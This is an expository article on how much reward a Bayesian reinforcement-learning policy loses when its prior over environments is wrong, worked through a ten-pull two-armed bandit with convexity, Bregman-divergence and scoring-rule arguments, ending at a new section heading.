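# How much a reinforcement learning policy loses when its prior over environments is wrong

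## Priors over environments, adaptive policies and the loss from a wrong prior

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns how to act from the rewards its actions bring. In many applications, it starts without knowing exactly which problem it faces. Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, give the example of a news website with a new reader. The site may make only a few recommendations before the reader leaves, so its results depend heavily on its starting assumptions about readers in general. Bayesian statistics expresses such assumptions as a prior, a probability distribution over the possibilities before any data arrive. A designer can write down a prior and compute a policy from it. A neural network trained on thousands of sample problems acquires one implicitly from the mix of problems in its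 training. Either prior may differ from the real mix of problems, and the agent then tends to earn less reward than it could have with the right prior.

### Environments and a ten-pull example

An environment is one fully specified decision problem, usually modelled as a Markov decision process (MDP). *Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning* (Kleine Buening, Dimitrakakis and colleagues, 2023) defines an MDP by a set of states, a set of actions, a rule that gives the probability of each next state, a reward between 0 and 1 for each state and action, and a horizon T, the number of steps. The return is the sum of the rewards over the T steps. A bandit is an MDP with a single state, in which the agent repeatedly chooses among a few actions, or "arms" (the name comes from slot machines), and receives a reward for each choice.

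In a bandit small enough to work through by hand, an agent has ten pulls and two arms. The safe arm always pays 0.5. The risky arm always pays 1 in the good environment and always pays 0 in the bad one. The agent knows these rules but not which environment it is in. The good environment occurs with probability p.

There are only two environments, so a single number p describes the whole environment distribution, that is, the probability that each environment actually occurs where the agent works. The design prior, the distribution the policy was tuned for, is also a single number, q, which may differ from p. One pull of the risky arm reveals which environment the agent is in, while pulling the safe arm reveals nothing, so the agent only has to decide whether and when to try the risky arm.

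### Policies that learn while they act

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. In an MDP that the agent knows completely, some policy that looks only at the current state is optimal. An agent that does not know its environment needs an adaptive policy, which picks each action based on the whole history so far. In the example, "Pull the risky arm once, stay with it if it gives a reward, otherwise switch to the safe arm for the remaining pulls" is an adaptive policy. "Pull the safe arm ten times" also counts, though it does not use the history.

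Write U(π, μ) for the expected return of policy π in environment μ. The expected return under a distribution β over environments is the weighted average

U(π, β) = Σ β(μ) U(π, μ).

Kleine Buening and colleagues point out that β can be read either as the agent's belief about which environment is likely or as the actual frequency with which environments occur. The prior is wrong when the two differ, so that the policy is optimal for a belief β₀ but the environments come from some other β.

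A Bayes-optimal policy for β is an adaptive policy with the highest U(π, β). The distribution must always be specified, because a policy that is Bayes-optimal for q = 0.9 may be poor when p is 0.05. For any β, at least one Bayes-optimal policy is deterministic. Finding it is usually hard because the number of adaptive policies grows exponentially with the horizon, and for most problems of practical size people have to use approximations.

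The agent's knowledge at each moment is a posterior, which it computes from its prior using Bayes' rule. It multiplies the prior weight of each environment by the probability of its observations in that environment, then rescales the weights so that they sum to one. In the ten-pull example, the posterior probability of the good environment stays at q through any number of safe pulls, then jumps to 1 or 0 at the first risky pull. A Bayes-optimal policy takes such future jumps into account when it values an action, so it may accept a lower expected reward now to gain information that it can use on the remaining pulls.

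Thompson sampling needs less computation. At each step the agent draws one environment at random from its current posterior and takes the action that would be best if that environment were the true one. With q = 0.3 in the example, the agent tries the risky arm with probability 0.3 on each pull until it has tried it once. The probability is still 0.3 on the tenth and last pull, when the agent can no longer use the information and the risky arm has an expected payment of 0.3 against a certain 0.5. So Thompson sampling can be suboptimal even when its prior is exactly right. Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, describe it as optimal for a different task, predicting what an expert who knew the environment would do.

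### Regret, Bayesian regret and mismatch loss

Three measures of shortfall are in common use, and they differ in the competitor they set the policy against.

The regret of a policy π in an environment μ is U*(μ) − U(π, μ), where U*(μ) is the best return an agent can get if it knows it is in μ. In the example, this agent earns 10 in the good environment and 5 in the bad one. A policy that pulls the safe arm ten times earns 5 in both, so its regret is 5 in the good environment and 0 in the bad one. This measure suits cases where one particular environment matters, such as the most dangerous one.

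Bayesian regret averages these figures over the environment distribution:

L(π, β) = Σ β(μ) [U*(μ) − U(π, μ)].

Bayesian regret compares a policy with an oracle that is told the environment at the start of every episode. It is therefore the most anyone could gain from a better policy and perfect information together. For the policy that always plays safe, Bayesian regret is 5p.

Mismatch loss has a more modest competitor, which knows how often each environment occurs but still has to find out by acting which one it is in. With U*(β) for the expected return of the Bayes-optimal policy for β,

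R(π, β) = U*(β) − U(π, β).

Kleine Buening and colleagues call this quantity the Bayes-optimal regret. It measures the loss from tuning the policy to the wrong distribution, with the agent's access to information unchanged.

The relation between the last two measures follows from the fact that three expected returns always stand in the same order:

U(π, β) ≤ U*(β) ≤ Σ β(μ) U*(μ).

On the left is the policy in use, in the middle the Bayes-optimal policy, on the right the oracle. The whole distance from left to right is the Bayesian regret of π. The middle term cuts it into two pieces, and so

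L(π, β) = L(π*(β), β) + R(π, β),

where π*(β) is the Bayes-optimal policy for β. In words, Bayesian regret equals the Bayes-optimal policy's own Bayesian regret plus the mismatch loss. Neither piece can be negative, which is why the mismatch loss never exceeds the Bayesian regret.

The term L(π*(β), β) does not depend on π. It is the regret from not knowing the environment in advance, and every agent without the oracle's information incurs at least that much. When two policies face the same β, this term cancels, so Bayesian regret and mismatch loss rank them the same way. When the distributions differ, Bayesian regret can mislead, since it may rise only because the environments in the new mix are harder to tell apart. In the example with p = 1, the environment is already known, so the always-safe policy's regret of 5 is all mismatch loss. For p between 0 and 1, some of its regret may be unavoidable.

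Kleine Buening and colleagues note that a wrong prior is only one source of mismatch loss. A policy computed approximately for the right β also has a positive R(π, β). To isolate the effect of the prior, one has to hold the exact policy π*(β₀) fixed and vary β. The loss measured for a trained network generally reflects both causes.

The other caution is that Simchowitz and colleagues compare Thompson sampling under a wrong prior with Thompson sampling under the right one, and that difference is not the mismatch loss. Thompson sampling can even earn more under the wrong prior. If p is 0.5 in the example, an agent with q = 0.9 tends to try the risky arm sooner than an agent with q = 0.5. Trying it sooner is better at this value of p, so the agent with the wrong prior earns more on average. This can't happen with Bayes-optimal policies, because no policy earns more on average than the one computed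 from the true distribution.

### Wrong weights, zero weights and missing environments

The mildest fault in a prior is to contain the right environments with the wrong weights, as when q is 0.05 and p is 0.5. Data can in principle make up for this, and for pure prediction there is a strong guarantee. A predictor's log-loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to what then happened. Ortega and colleagues recall a standard result that a Bayesian predictor's total log-loss exceeds that of a predictor that knew the true source by at most the logarithm of 1/w, where w is the prior weight on that source. A weight of one in a thousand therefore adds at most about ten bits, however long the sequence runs.

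The guarantee is weaker for an agent that acts, because its actions determine which data it sees. If q is low enough, the Bayes-optimal agent for q pulls the safe arm ten times and ends the episode with the same q it started with. Simchowitz and colleagues mention the common view that a prior needs only a "grain of truth", a small weight on the actual environment, for a Bayesian agent to correct itself eventually. They accept this view for very long horizons but find it uninformative for short ones, where the episode ends before the agent has corrected itself.

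A zero weight on the true environment is worse, because Bayes' rule multiplies by that zero at every update. With q = 0 in the good environment, the agent plays safe, receives 0.5 each time as it expected, and never sees evidence that its prior is wrong. With q = 1 in the bad environment, the agent pulls the risky arm and receives 0. Its prior gave that outcome probability zero, so Bayes' rule requires dividing by zero and the posterior is undefined. Simchowitz and colleagues allow any distribution in this case and suggest the original prior as a default. Under that convention the agent returns to q = 1, pulls the risky arm ten times and earns nothing. A different convention could send it to the safe arm after one pull. The loss therefore depends on the convention as well as the prior, and a designer may never have considered the convention.

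In the third kind of fault the model class leaves the true environment out altogether. Suppose that the risky arm pays 1 on its first three pulls and 0 afterwards. No value of q describes this. The first payment makes the agent certain that it is in the good environment, and the fourth pull contradicts everything it believes. In formal terms this looks much like a zero weight, but the repair is different. A designer can cure q = 0 by choosing a better number, whereas here someone has to think of the missing environment and add it to the class. Ortega and colleagues call a problem realizable when the class does contain the true source, and their analysis assumes that it does. (They also use the word for a separate condition, that the network is able to represent the optimal solution.)

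The definition of mismatch loss covers all three faults. The loss depends only on the true distribution and what the policy does after each history, so one can evaluate a policy without knowing which prior it is based on, or whether it is based on one.

### How training gives a network a prior

Most agents of practical interest are produced by training and have no explicit prior and no step that computes a posterior. The link to Bayesian theory is clearest in memory-based meta-learning, which trains networks that carry information from one step to the next. Each training round clears the network's memory, draws an environment from a sampling distribution without identifying it to the network, lets the network act for one episode, and adjusts the weights to raise the return. The weights stay fixed after training, so the agent holds anything it learns about a new environment in its memory.

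Ortega and colleagues explain why this leads to Bayesian behaviour. The average return over many sampled episodes is a Monte Carlo estimate of U(π, β₀), with the sampling distribution as β₀. If training maximises this average, it has found the Bayes-optimal policy for the sampling distribution. The sampling distribution is therefore the design prior, even if nobody thought of it as one.

The updating also comes from training. Suppose a network trains on the ten-pull example, with the good environment in 30% of episodes. The environment is then good in 30% of the training episodes where the agent has so far made only safe pulls, and in all of those where the risky arm has returned 1. These frequencies are the posterior probabilities of the good environment, so a network that responds well on average to each history responds as if it had applied Bayes' rule.

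Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, tested the prediction on ten prediction tasks and four two-armed bandits, all with known optimal solutions and episodes of twenty steps. They trained small recurrent networks ten times on each task and compared them with the exact solution over 500 episodes. For the bandits they compared rewards, since different policies can be equally good. The trained networks were virtually indistinguishable from the Bayes-optimal agents, and separate training runs converged on the same behaviour.

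Mikulik and colleagues also compared the networks' internal states with those of a Bayes-optimal agent by fitting maps between them. The Bayes-optimal agent could reproduce the networks' computation closely, but the reverse did not always hold. In a bandit with random payments of 0 or 1, a Bayes-optimal agent has to remember only the number of successes and failures on each arm. The researchers suspect that the networks remember more than this, for instance the order of the outcomes. The behavioural result is firmer, because even untrained networks scored well on the similarity of internal states.

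These tests drew their episodes from the training distribution. They support the claim that the network has absorbed that distribution as a prior, but they don't show what happens under another distribution. The claim holds only if the network can represent the optimal policy and training reaches it. Mikulik and colleagues warn that one or both conditions may fail in more complex tasks. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) restates the result for sequence predictors with the same two conditions.

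The training objective also puts no constraint on how the network responds to histories that never occurred in training. Ortega and colleagues observe that its response then depends on how it happens to generalise. An exact Bayesian agent has the corresponding problem after an "impossible" payment, when its posterior is undefined and it needs a convention. In a network, the convention is a by-product of training rather than something a designer chose.

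Training of this kind also does not protect the agent against errors in the sampling distribution. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) describes the resulting agents as ambiguity-neutral, meaning that they act in new situations as if they knew the probabilities. It contrasts them with people, who tend to act differently when they notice that they lack knowledge. Ortega and colleagues similarly describe strategies that minimise an expected loss as brittle under model uncertainty.

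A design prior can arise without a deliberate choice of tasks. Ortega and colleagues show that an agent with finite memory that learns from one long stream of data must return to some memory state repeatedly. The stretches between those returns work like separate training episodes, so the agent can acquire a prior over "tasks" that no one defined, and the designer has little control over what that prior contains.

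### The question in robust Bayesian statistics

Statisticians have long studied wrong priors in robust Bayesian analysis, which Berger's *An Overview of Robust Bayesian Analysis* defines as "the study of the sensitivity of Bayesian answers to uncertain inputs". One line of work replaces the single prior with a class of priors around it. In the ε-contamination class, for example, each prior is a mixture that gives weight 1 − ε to the original prior and weight ε to some other distribution. *Robust Bayes and Empirical Bayes Analysis with ε-Contaminated Priors* (Berger and Berliner, 1986) studies how widely posterior probabilities can vary over that class and how to use the data to choose a good prior from it.

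Kadane and Chuang's *Stable Decision Problems* (1976) contains the closest precursor of mismatch loss. They start from de Finetti's remark that any opinion, especially the initial one, is "only vaguely acceptable". Edwards, Lindman and Savage had already shown that sufficiently informative data can bring the posteriors from different priors close together. Kadane and Chuang instead studied the consequences for decisions. They take the loss from acting on an approximate opinion, subtract the smallest loss attainable under the true one, and call the difference the worth of knowing the truth. This is the mismatch loss, stated in terms of losses (negative returns) instead of returns.

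They call a decision problem strongly stable if that difference shrinks to zero whenever the approximate opinion and the true one both converge to the same limit. Every bounded loss function that varies continuously with the unknown quantity, uniformly across decisions, has this property under any opinion. Squared-error loss on the whole real line lacks it, as they show by adding a probability of 1/n at the point n. The added probability vanishes as n grows, so the distributions converge. But the mean still moves by about 1, so the excess loss from using the old mean stays near 1.

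A jump in the loss can cause a similar problem even when the loss is bounded. Kadane and Chuang consider a choice between two decisions, one right when the unknown quantity is at or below a threshold and the other right when it is above. If the prior puts enough probability exactly on the threshold, moving that probability up by an arbitrarily small amount changes which decision is best.

Kadane and Srinivasan (1996), in *Bayesian Robustness and Stability*, restate the definition for errors in the prior alone. In the simpler of their two versions, the decision is chosen for one fixed prior while the true prior varies around it, as with a policy after deployment. Stability in this sense concerns limits and doesn't give the loss at a particular distance between the priors. Their set-up also treats the observations as given. In a bandit, the agent's observations depend on its actions, so a wrong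 prior can affect what it observes, as it does for the agent with a low q that never pulls the risky arm.

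## Calculating the loss exactly and reading its shape

For a finite set of environments, the mismatch loss comes from a table of expected returns. Each row is a candidate policy, each column is an environment, and each cell holds U(π, μ). Androulakis and Dimitrakakis (2014), in *Generalised Entropy MDPs and Minimax Regret*, write such a row as a vector with one entry per MDP. The calculation runs as follows:

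1. Evaluate every candidate policy in every environment and fill in the table.
2. Average each row, using the true distribution β as the weights. The average for policy π is U(π, β).
3. Take the highest average, which is U*(β), and subtract the average of the policy in use. The difference is R(π, β).

A change in β affects only the weights, so one table serves for every environment distribution.

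Filling the table takes most of the work. Over a short horizon, one can trace every possible history by hand or by program. Androulakis and Dimitrakakis give a closed form for a policy that looks only at the current state, in an episode that continues after each step with probability γ. The vector of returns from each starting state is (I − γP)⁻¹ρ, where P holds the transition probabilities under the policy and ρ the rewards. The time needed for the inversion grows with the cube of the number of states. When there are too many policies to evaluate exactly, Androulakis and Dimitrakakis estimate the returns by simulation. The candidates must include the best adaptive policy for β. Otherwise, step 3 starts from too low a figure and understates the loss.

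### Solving the ten-pull example

Even ten pulls of two arms allow 349,526 different deterministic policies. One of them never pulls the risky arm. Each of the others first pulls it at some pull k, then follows one plan if it pays 1 and another if it pays 0. Almost all of these plans are foolish, because the agent knows its environment after the first risky pull and should stay with the better arm from then on. The only real choice is k. A policy that first tries the risky arm at pull k and then chooses sensibly earns 10.5 − 0.5k in the good environment and 4.5 in the bad one. Waiting therefore costs half a point per pull in the good environment and gains nothing in the bad one, so an agent that is going to try the risky arm should do so at once. Two rows remain:

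| Policy | Good environment | Bad environment | Average at probability p of good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Try the risky arm once, then keep the better arm | 10 | 4.5 | 4.5 + 5.5p |

The 4.5 is one pull that pays nothing followed by nine safe pulls at 0.5. The optimal value is

U*(p) = max(5, 4.5 + 5.5p),

and the two policies tie at p = 1/11, or about 0.09.

Backward induction gives the same answer without a list of policies. Let V_n(p) be the best expected return when n pulls remain and the agent has not yet tried the risky arm, with V₀ = 0. Then

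V_n(p) = max{0.5 + V_{n−1}(p), np + 0.5(n − 1)(1 − p)}.

The first option is one more safe pull, and the second is an immediate trial. Working up from n = 1 to n = 10 gives the formula above. *Convex Is Back* (2025) describes the general version, a belief MDP, in which the state is the agent's current beliefs and Bayes' rule gives the next state.

With T pulls instead of ten, the switch comes at p = 1/(T + 1). For a single pull this is 1/2, where the two arms have the same expected payment. Over ten pulls, the agent should try the risky arm at p = 0.1, even though the expected payment from that pull is 0.1 and the other arm pays 0.5 for certain. *Information-directed sampling for bandits* (2025) reports the same pattern in a two-state problem, where for a range of beliefs the optimal policy picks the action with the lower expected immediate reward.

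A design prior of q = 0.05 is below the switch at 1/11, so the policy tuned to it always plays safe. This policy loses nothing when p is at most 1/11 and loses 5.5p − 0.5 when p is higher. The policy tuned to q = 0.5 tries the risky arm once. It loses 0.5 − 5.5p when p is below 1/11 and nothing otherwise.

| True p | Oracle's return | Best adaptive return | Loss if tuned to 0.05 | Loss if tuned to 0.5 |
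|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.05 | 5.25 | 5 | 0 | 0.225 |
| 1/11 | 5.45 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 7.5 | 7.25 | 2.25 | 0 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 5 | 0 |

At p = 0.5 the always-safe policy has a Bayesian regret of 2.5. Of this, 0.25 comes from not knowing the environment in advance, and the other 2.25 is mismatch loss.

The size of the error in the prior is a poor guide to these losses. A policy tuned to p = 0.5 loses nothing when p is actually 1, an error of 0.5, but a policy tuned to p = 0.05 loses 2.25 when p is actually 0.5, a smaller error of 0.45.

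### Straight lines below a convex curve

The pattern in the table is general, and one can prove it in a few steps. Take two environment distributions β₁ and β₂ and mix them: toss a coin that lands heads with probability λ, draw the environment from β₂ on heads and from β₁ on tails. Write β_λ = (1 − λ)β₁ + λβ₂ for the mixture. For any fixed policy,

U(π, β_λ) = (1 − λ)U(π, β₁) + λU(π, β₂),

because the probabilities enter U(π, β) only as weights on fixed numbers. The expected return is therefore linear in the distribution. With two environments its graph is a straight line whose end heights are the two entries in the policy's row. Grünwald and Dawid (2004), in *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory*, use the coin argument to prove linearity in a wider setting that allows infinite losses.

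A policy that learns still produces a straight line, because U(π, μ) already includes the effect of its learning. The policy that tries the risky arm once behaves quite differently in the two environments, but it earns 10 in one and 4.5 in the other regardless of how often each occurs.

The optimal value is the maximum of all these linear functions. To see that it is convex, let π be Bayes-optimal for the mixture β_λ. Then

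U*(β_λ) = (1 − λ)U(π, β₁) + λU(π, β₂) ≤ (1 − λ)U*(β₁) + λU*(β₂).

The inequality holds because π may be suboptimal for β₁ or β₂ alone. An agent that saw the coin could use separate policies for heads and tails, and would do at least as well as an agent with one policy for both. Androulakis and Dimitrakakis add that a finite problem with a fixed, finite horizon has only finitely many deterministic policies, so U* is piecewise linear. Its graph is a chain of straight segments for two environments and a surface made of flat facets for three.

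Let π₀ be Bayes-optimal for a design prior β₀. Its line meets the curve U* at β₀, since U(π₀, β₀) = U*(β₀), and lies on or below the curve everywhere else, since no policy can exceed the maximum. Such a line is called a supporting line. The tangent is the only supporting line where the curve is smooth, but there are many at a corner. In the example, the curve has a corner at q = 1/11, where the supporting lines include the flat line of the always-safe policy, the line of the other policy, with slope 5.5, and the line of any random mixture of the two. The loss then depends on how the designer broke the tie as well as on the design prior.

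Ties can lead to larger losses when the prior is certain. With q = 1, pulling the risky arm ten times whatever happens is also Bayes-optimal, because it earns 10 in the only environment that the prior allows. This policy's line runs from 0 at p = 0 to 10 at p = 1. In the bad environment it loses 5, ten times the loss of the policy that tries the risky arm once. This is the zero-weight problem in geometric form, because optimality at q = 1 does not constrain the policy's return in the bad environment.

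The mismatch loss R(π₀, β) = U*(β) − U(π₀, β) is a convex function minus a linear one, so it is convex in β. It is zero at β₀ and never negative. Convexity also limits how fast the loss can build up between the design prior and any other distribution β:

R(π₀, (1 − λ)β₀ + λβ) ≤ λR(π₀, β).

If the true distribution moves halfway back towards the design prior, the loss falls by at least half. In the example, the point halfway between 0.05 and 0.5 is 0.275, where the always-safe policy loses 1.01 instead of 2.25.

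Kleine Buening and colleagues show these quantities in one diagram. The horizontal axis runs from certainty of one MDP to certainty of another, and the vertical axis is expected return. The optimal value is a convex curve, and the oracle's return is the straight line joining its ends. The return of the policy tuned to β₀ is a straight line that touches the curve at β₀. The return of an arbitrary fixed policy is a lower straight line. The vertical distance from any point on this lowest line up to the curve is the mismatch loss, and the distance up to the oracle's line is the Bayesian regret. In the ten-pull version of the diagram, the oracle's line rises from 5 to 10, while the optimal value is flat until p = 1/11 and then rises in a straight line to 10.

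### Algorithms that are re-tuned to each prior

The return is guaranteed to be linear in β only if the policy stays the same while the environment distribution changes. An algorithm such as Thompson sampling takes a prior as an input, so giving it the correct prior at every value of β changes the policy along with the weights, and its return need not follow a straight line.

Kleine Buening and colleagues ran into this with two randomly generated MDPs and a horizon of five steps. They plotted Bayesian regret against the probability of one MDP. The Bayes-optimal policy produced straight segments, while a variant of Thompson sampling called PSRL produced a quadratic curve. PSRL draws one environment at the start of an episode and follows that environment's optimal policy throughout. Its expected return under a correct prior is

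Σ_μ Σ_ν β(μ) β(ν) U(π*(ν), μ),

where ν is the environment it draws and μ is the true one. Each probability now enters twice, once through the world and once through the policy.

In the ten-pull example, PSRL draws the good environment with probability p and then pulls the risky arm ten times; otherwise it pulls the safe arm every time. Its expected return is 5 − 5p + 10p², a parabola in p. Thompson sampling that redraws at every pull gives a polynomial of degree 11. If the prior stays at q while the true probability p varies, PSRL earns 5(1 − q) + 10qp, which is a straight line in p again.

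This line meets the parabola at p = q, but it usually crosses the parabola there instead of being tangent to it, because PSRL, like ordinary Thompson sampling, is not optimal even for the prior it is given. At p = 0.7, PSRL earns 6.4 with the correct prior and 7 with q = 1, while the policy that tries the risky arm once earns 8.35.

The optimal value U* also comes from re-tuning the policy at each β, since a different policy may be optimal at each one. Its graph has straight segments only because one policy stays optimal over a range of β.

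### The largest loss occurs in a single environment

Any distribution β over finitely many environments is a weighted average of distributions that each put all their probability on one environment. Convexity then gives

R(π, β) ≤ Σ β(μ) R(π, μ) ≤ max_μ R(π, μ),

so no mixture of environments can cause a larger mismatch loss than the worst single environment. Kleine Buening and colleagues credit the bandit version of this result to Tor Lattimore. They prove it by another route. They replace the Bayes-optimal policy for β with the best policy for each separate environment, which can only raise the return it is compared with.

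The result makes the worst-case loss much easier to calculate than the loss under a prior that spreads probability over several environments. When only one environment is possible, the agent has nothing to find out, and R(π, μ) is the ordinary regret U*(μ) − U(π, μ). Computing it requires the optimal policy for each known environment and the return of the policy in use, but not a Bayes-optimal adaptive policy, which is usually the hardest part to compute. In the example, the worst-case loss is 5 for the always-safe policy and 0.5 for the policy that tries the risky arm once. A random mixture of the two has a smaller worst-case loss than either.

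These maxima are taken over all distributions, including those that make one environment certain, but a designer can often rule some of these out. *Optimal Grouping for Group Minimax Hypothesis Testing* (Varshney and Varshney, 2013) studies a related loss when the prior lies in a known interval, and shows that the maximum falls at one of the interval's ends. The same convexity argument applies here. If p is known to lie between 0.02 and 0.3, the always-safe policy loses at most 1.15, at p = 0.3, and the other policy loses at most 0.39, at p = 0.02. With more environments and a region bounded by flat sides, the maximum can be found by checking the region's corners. Convexity also means that, with two environments, the ε-regret set, which contains the distributions under which the loss stays below ε, is an interval.

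### Bregman divergences and proper scoring rules

The height of a convex curve above one of its tangents has a name in other fields. For a convex, differentiable function G, the Bregman divergence from β₀ to β is

D_G(β, β₀) = G(β) − G(β₀) − ∇G(β₀)·(β − β₀).

The last two terms subtract the tangent at β₀, evaluated at β. If G is U*, the tangent is the expected return of the policy tuned to β₀, and so

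R(π*(β₀), β) = D_{U*}(β, β₀).

Varshney and Varshney (2008), in *Quantization of Prior Probabilities for Hypothesis Testing*, work out the case of a single decision. An observer receives a noisy measurement and must decide which of two hypotheses is true. The best rule compares the ratio of the measurement's likelihoods under the two hypotheses with a threshold set by the prior. In one of their examples, a referee judging fouls can remember only a few categories of player, and so must use one prior for everybody in a category even though players foul at different rates. The expected cost of the referee's fixed rule is linear in the true foul rate, and this line is tangent to the curve of lowest achievable cost at the prior the referee used. Their 2013 paper identifies the gap between the line and the curve as a Bregman divergence. The mismatch loss has the same structure, with an adaptive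 policy in place of the threshold.

Bregman divergences are generally not symmetric. In the example, the loss is 2.25 when the policy is tuned to 0.05 and the truth is 0.5, but 0.225 when those values are swapped. The loss is convex in the true distribution, but Varshney and Varshney (2008) point out that it need not be convex in the design prior, although in their problem it still has a single minimum, at the true prior. With p fixed at 0.5 in the ten-pull example, the loss is a step function of q, equal to 2.25 for every q below 1/11 and zero for every q above. Improving the design prior from 0.01 to 0.08 would therefore not reduce the loss, while a further small improvement to 0.10 would eliminate it.

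The mismatch loss can also be understood through proper scoring rules. A scoring rule scores a forecaster's stated distribution against what then happens, and it is proper if stating the true distribution maximises the expected score. Suppose a forecaster states a prior q and is scored by the return of the policy that is Bayes-optimal for q. The score in environment μ is U(π*(q), μ). Under the true distribution p, its expectation is U(π*(q), p), which is at most U*(p), the value at q = p. The scoring rule is therefore proper, and the expected score lost by stating q instead of p is the mismatch loss.

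Grünwald and Dawid use this construction to recast almost any decision problem as a proper scoring rule. *Proper local scoring rules* (2011) defines a divergence as the expected score of a wrong report minus that of an honest one, where a score is a loss, so lower is better. For the Brier score, the divergence is the sum of the squared differences between the two sets of probabilities, and for the logarithmic score it is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Each decision problem has its own divergence, so a general-purpose distance between priors may rank errors differently from the agent's loss.

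*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) describes how to recover the scores from the graph by drawing the tangent at the reported belief and reading its heights at the two ends. In the example, the tangent at q = 0.5 ends at 4.5 and 10, the returns of the matching policy in the bad and good environments. Every q strictly between 1/11 and 1 has this tangent. The resulting rule is proper but not strictly proper, because an honest report scores no higher than many dishonest ones.

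### Where the loss stays at zero and where it grows

A result of Schervish from 1989, which *Learning Against Nature* (2026) uses, explains how the local shape of U* determines the loss. For a question with two possible answers, any proper scoring rule is equivalent to a portfolio of yes-or-no decisions. Each decision has a threshold, the probability at which the decision-maker is indifferent. The second derivative G″(t) gives the density of decisions with their threshold near t. Expanding G around the design prior q then gives, for p above q,

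R = ∫ (p − t) G″(t) dt, with t running from q to p.

When p is below q, the integral runs from p to q and the factor is t − p. Only thresholds between the two priors contribute to the loss, because at any other threshold both priors lead to the same decision. Each of these thresholds contributes its weight times its distance from the true probability.

The ten-pull example has a single threshold, at 1/11, where the slope of U* jumps by 5.5. If both priors lie on the same side of it, the loss is zero. Otherwise the loss is 5.5 × |p − 1/11|. This rule reproduces every loss in the table above.

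If the thresholds are instead spread evenly with density h, the integral is ½h(p − q)². In this smooth case, a small change in the distribution causes no loss to first order, because the policy was at an optimum and the tangent matches the slope of the curve there. The loss comes only from the curvature. For example, a forecaster who states a probability q and is penalized by the squared difference between q and an outcome of 0 or 1 has an expected excess loss of (p − q)². An error of 0.1 adds 0.01 to the expected loss, and an error of 0.2 adds 0.04.

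De Lara and Gossner (2019), in *Payoffs-Beliefs Duality and the Value of Information*, classify the local cases for any finite number of states. Their subject is the gain from receiving a signal, but a short argument carries the results over. A signal turns the prior β₀ into a random posterior b whose average is β₀. The signal is worth E[U*(b)] − U*(β₀). Since the policy π₀ tuned to β₀ has a linear return, U*(β₀) = U(π₀, β₀) = E[U(π₀, b)]. The value of the signal is therefore

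E[U*(b) − U(π₀, b)] = E[R(π₀, b)],

which is the mismatch loss of π₀ averaged over the posteriors.

Their insurance example contains all three cases. A customer decides how much insurance to buy against a loss, if any, and the insurer charges a fixed fee plus a price per unit of cover. Below some threshold probability of loss, about 0.334 in their numerical case, the customer buys nothing. A small change in the probability doesn't change this decision, so a weak signal is worth exactly zero. Above the threshold, the customer buys cover and adjusts the amount smoothly as the probability changes. A signal that shifts the probability by ε in either direction then has a value proportional to ε². At the threshold itself, the customer is indifferent between no insurance and a substantial policy, and the signal's value is proportional to ε.

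In the first case, there is a region around the design prior where a wrong prior causes no mismatch loss. De Lara and Gossner define a prior's "confidence set" as the set of beliefs at which every action optimal for the prior remains optimal. They bound the value of a signal by a constant times the expected distance from the posterior to this set. In the ten-pull example, the confidence set runs from 0 to 1/11 for a design prior of 0.05 and from 1/11 to 1 for a design prior of 0.5. A design prior exactly at the corner has no such margin on one side. If the designer chose to play safe there, the loss grows by 5.5 per unit increase in p above 1/11.

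Bandits and MDPs with finitely many states, actions and steps belong to the piecewise-linear case, so their loss is exactly zero near most design priors. The region of zero loss may be tiny, though. A longer problem can have many policies that are each optimal over a narrow range of priors, which gives U* many short segments with slight corners between them. At the scale of a realistic error in the prior, U* is then hard to distinguish from a smooth curve, and the loss grows roughly quadratically. A truly smooth U* requires a continuum of policies. Varshney and Varshney's hypothesis test has one despite involving only a single decision, because the measurement is continuous and the threshold can shift by any amount.

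The local shape of the loss determines how it scales with the error, but not its size. De Lara and Gossner note that the constants in their bounds depend on the whole set of available actions. A strongly curved quadratic loss can exceed a linear loss with a shallow corner for all errors large enough to matter.

### Exploring too little and exploring too much

The worst-case losses of the two policies in the example are very unequal, 5 against 0.5, because one trial provides so much information. An agent that explores unnecessarily gives up one safe payment, sees that the risky arm pays 0, and plays correctly for the remaining nine pulls. An agent that fails to explore in the good environment loses half a point on every pull and never observes anything that would reveal its mistake.

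A general form makes the comparison easier. Let a be what the agent gains in the good environment by trying the risky arm at once, compared with always playing safe. Let b be what it loses in the bad environment by doing so. The switch then comes at

p* = b/(a + b),

and a policy tuned to the wrong side of p* loses (a + b) × |p − p*|. The loss rises equally steeply in both directions. The asymmetry comes from the position of p*, because a small b puts the switch near zero. This leaves little room below it for an over-eager agent to be wrong, and a great deal of room above it for a timid one.

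With T pulls, a is T/2 while b stays at 0.5, so the asymmetry grows in proportion to the horizon. It disappears with only one pull, because information is then useless. It also shrinks if the agent needs several pulls to judge the risky arm, as it would with noisy payments, because b then includes the loss from all of those pulls.

The asymmetry reverses when b exceeds a. This can happen if trying the risky arm does damage. If each pull of it in the bad environment reduced the return by an extra penalty c, b would be 0.5 + c and would exceed a once c passed 4.5. Irreversibility can have the same effect without an extra penalty. If the first risky pull in the bad environment breaks the machine, so that neither arm yields anything afterwards, the agent still learns which environment it is in but can no longer use the knowledge. Its return is 0 instead of 4.5, and b rises to 5, equal to a. If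 the risky arm also yields only 0.6 per pull in the good environment, ten pulls of it return 6, compared with 5 from the safe arm, and a falls to 1.

| Version of the example | Worst loss from never trying (a) | Worst loss from trying at once (b) | Switch p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, ten pulls | 5 | 0.5 | 1/11 |
| One pull | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1/2 |
| Ten pulls, a failed trial ends all payments | 5 | 5 | 1/2 |
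| The same, and the risky arm pays 0.6 when good | 1 | 5 | 5/6 |

In the last version, the agent should try the risky arm only if the good environment has a probability above 5/6. A design prior of 0.5 now leads to the always-safe policy, which loses at most 1. With a design prior of 0.9, the agent tries the risky arm immediately, which loses 5 if the environment is bad and 2 if the two environments are equally common.

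## Finding the environment distributions under which a policy stays near-optimal

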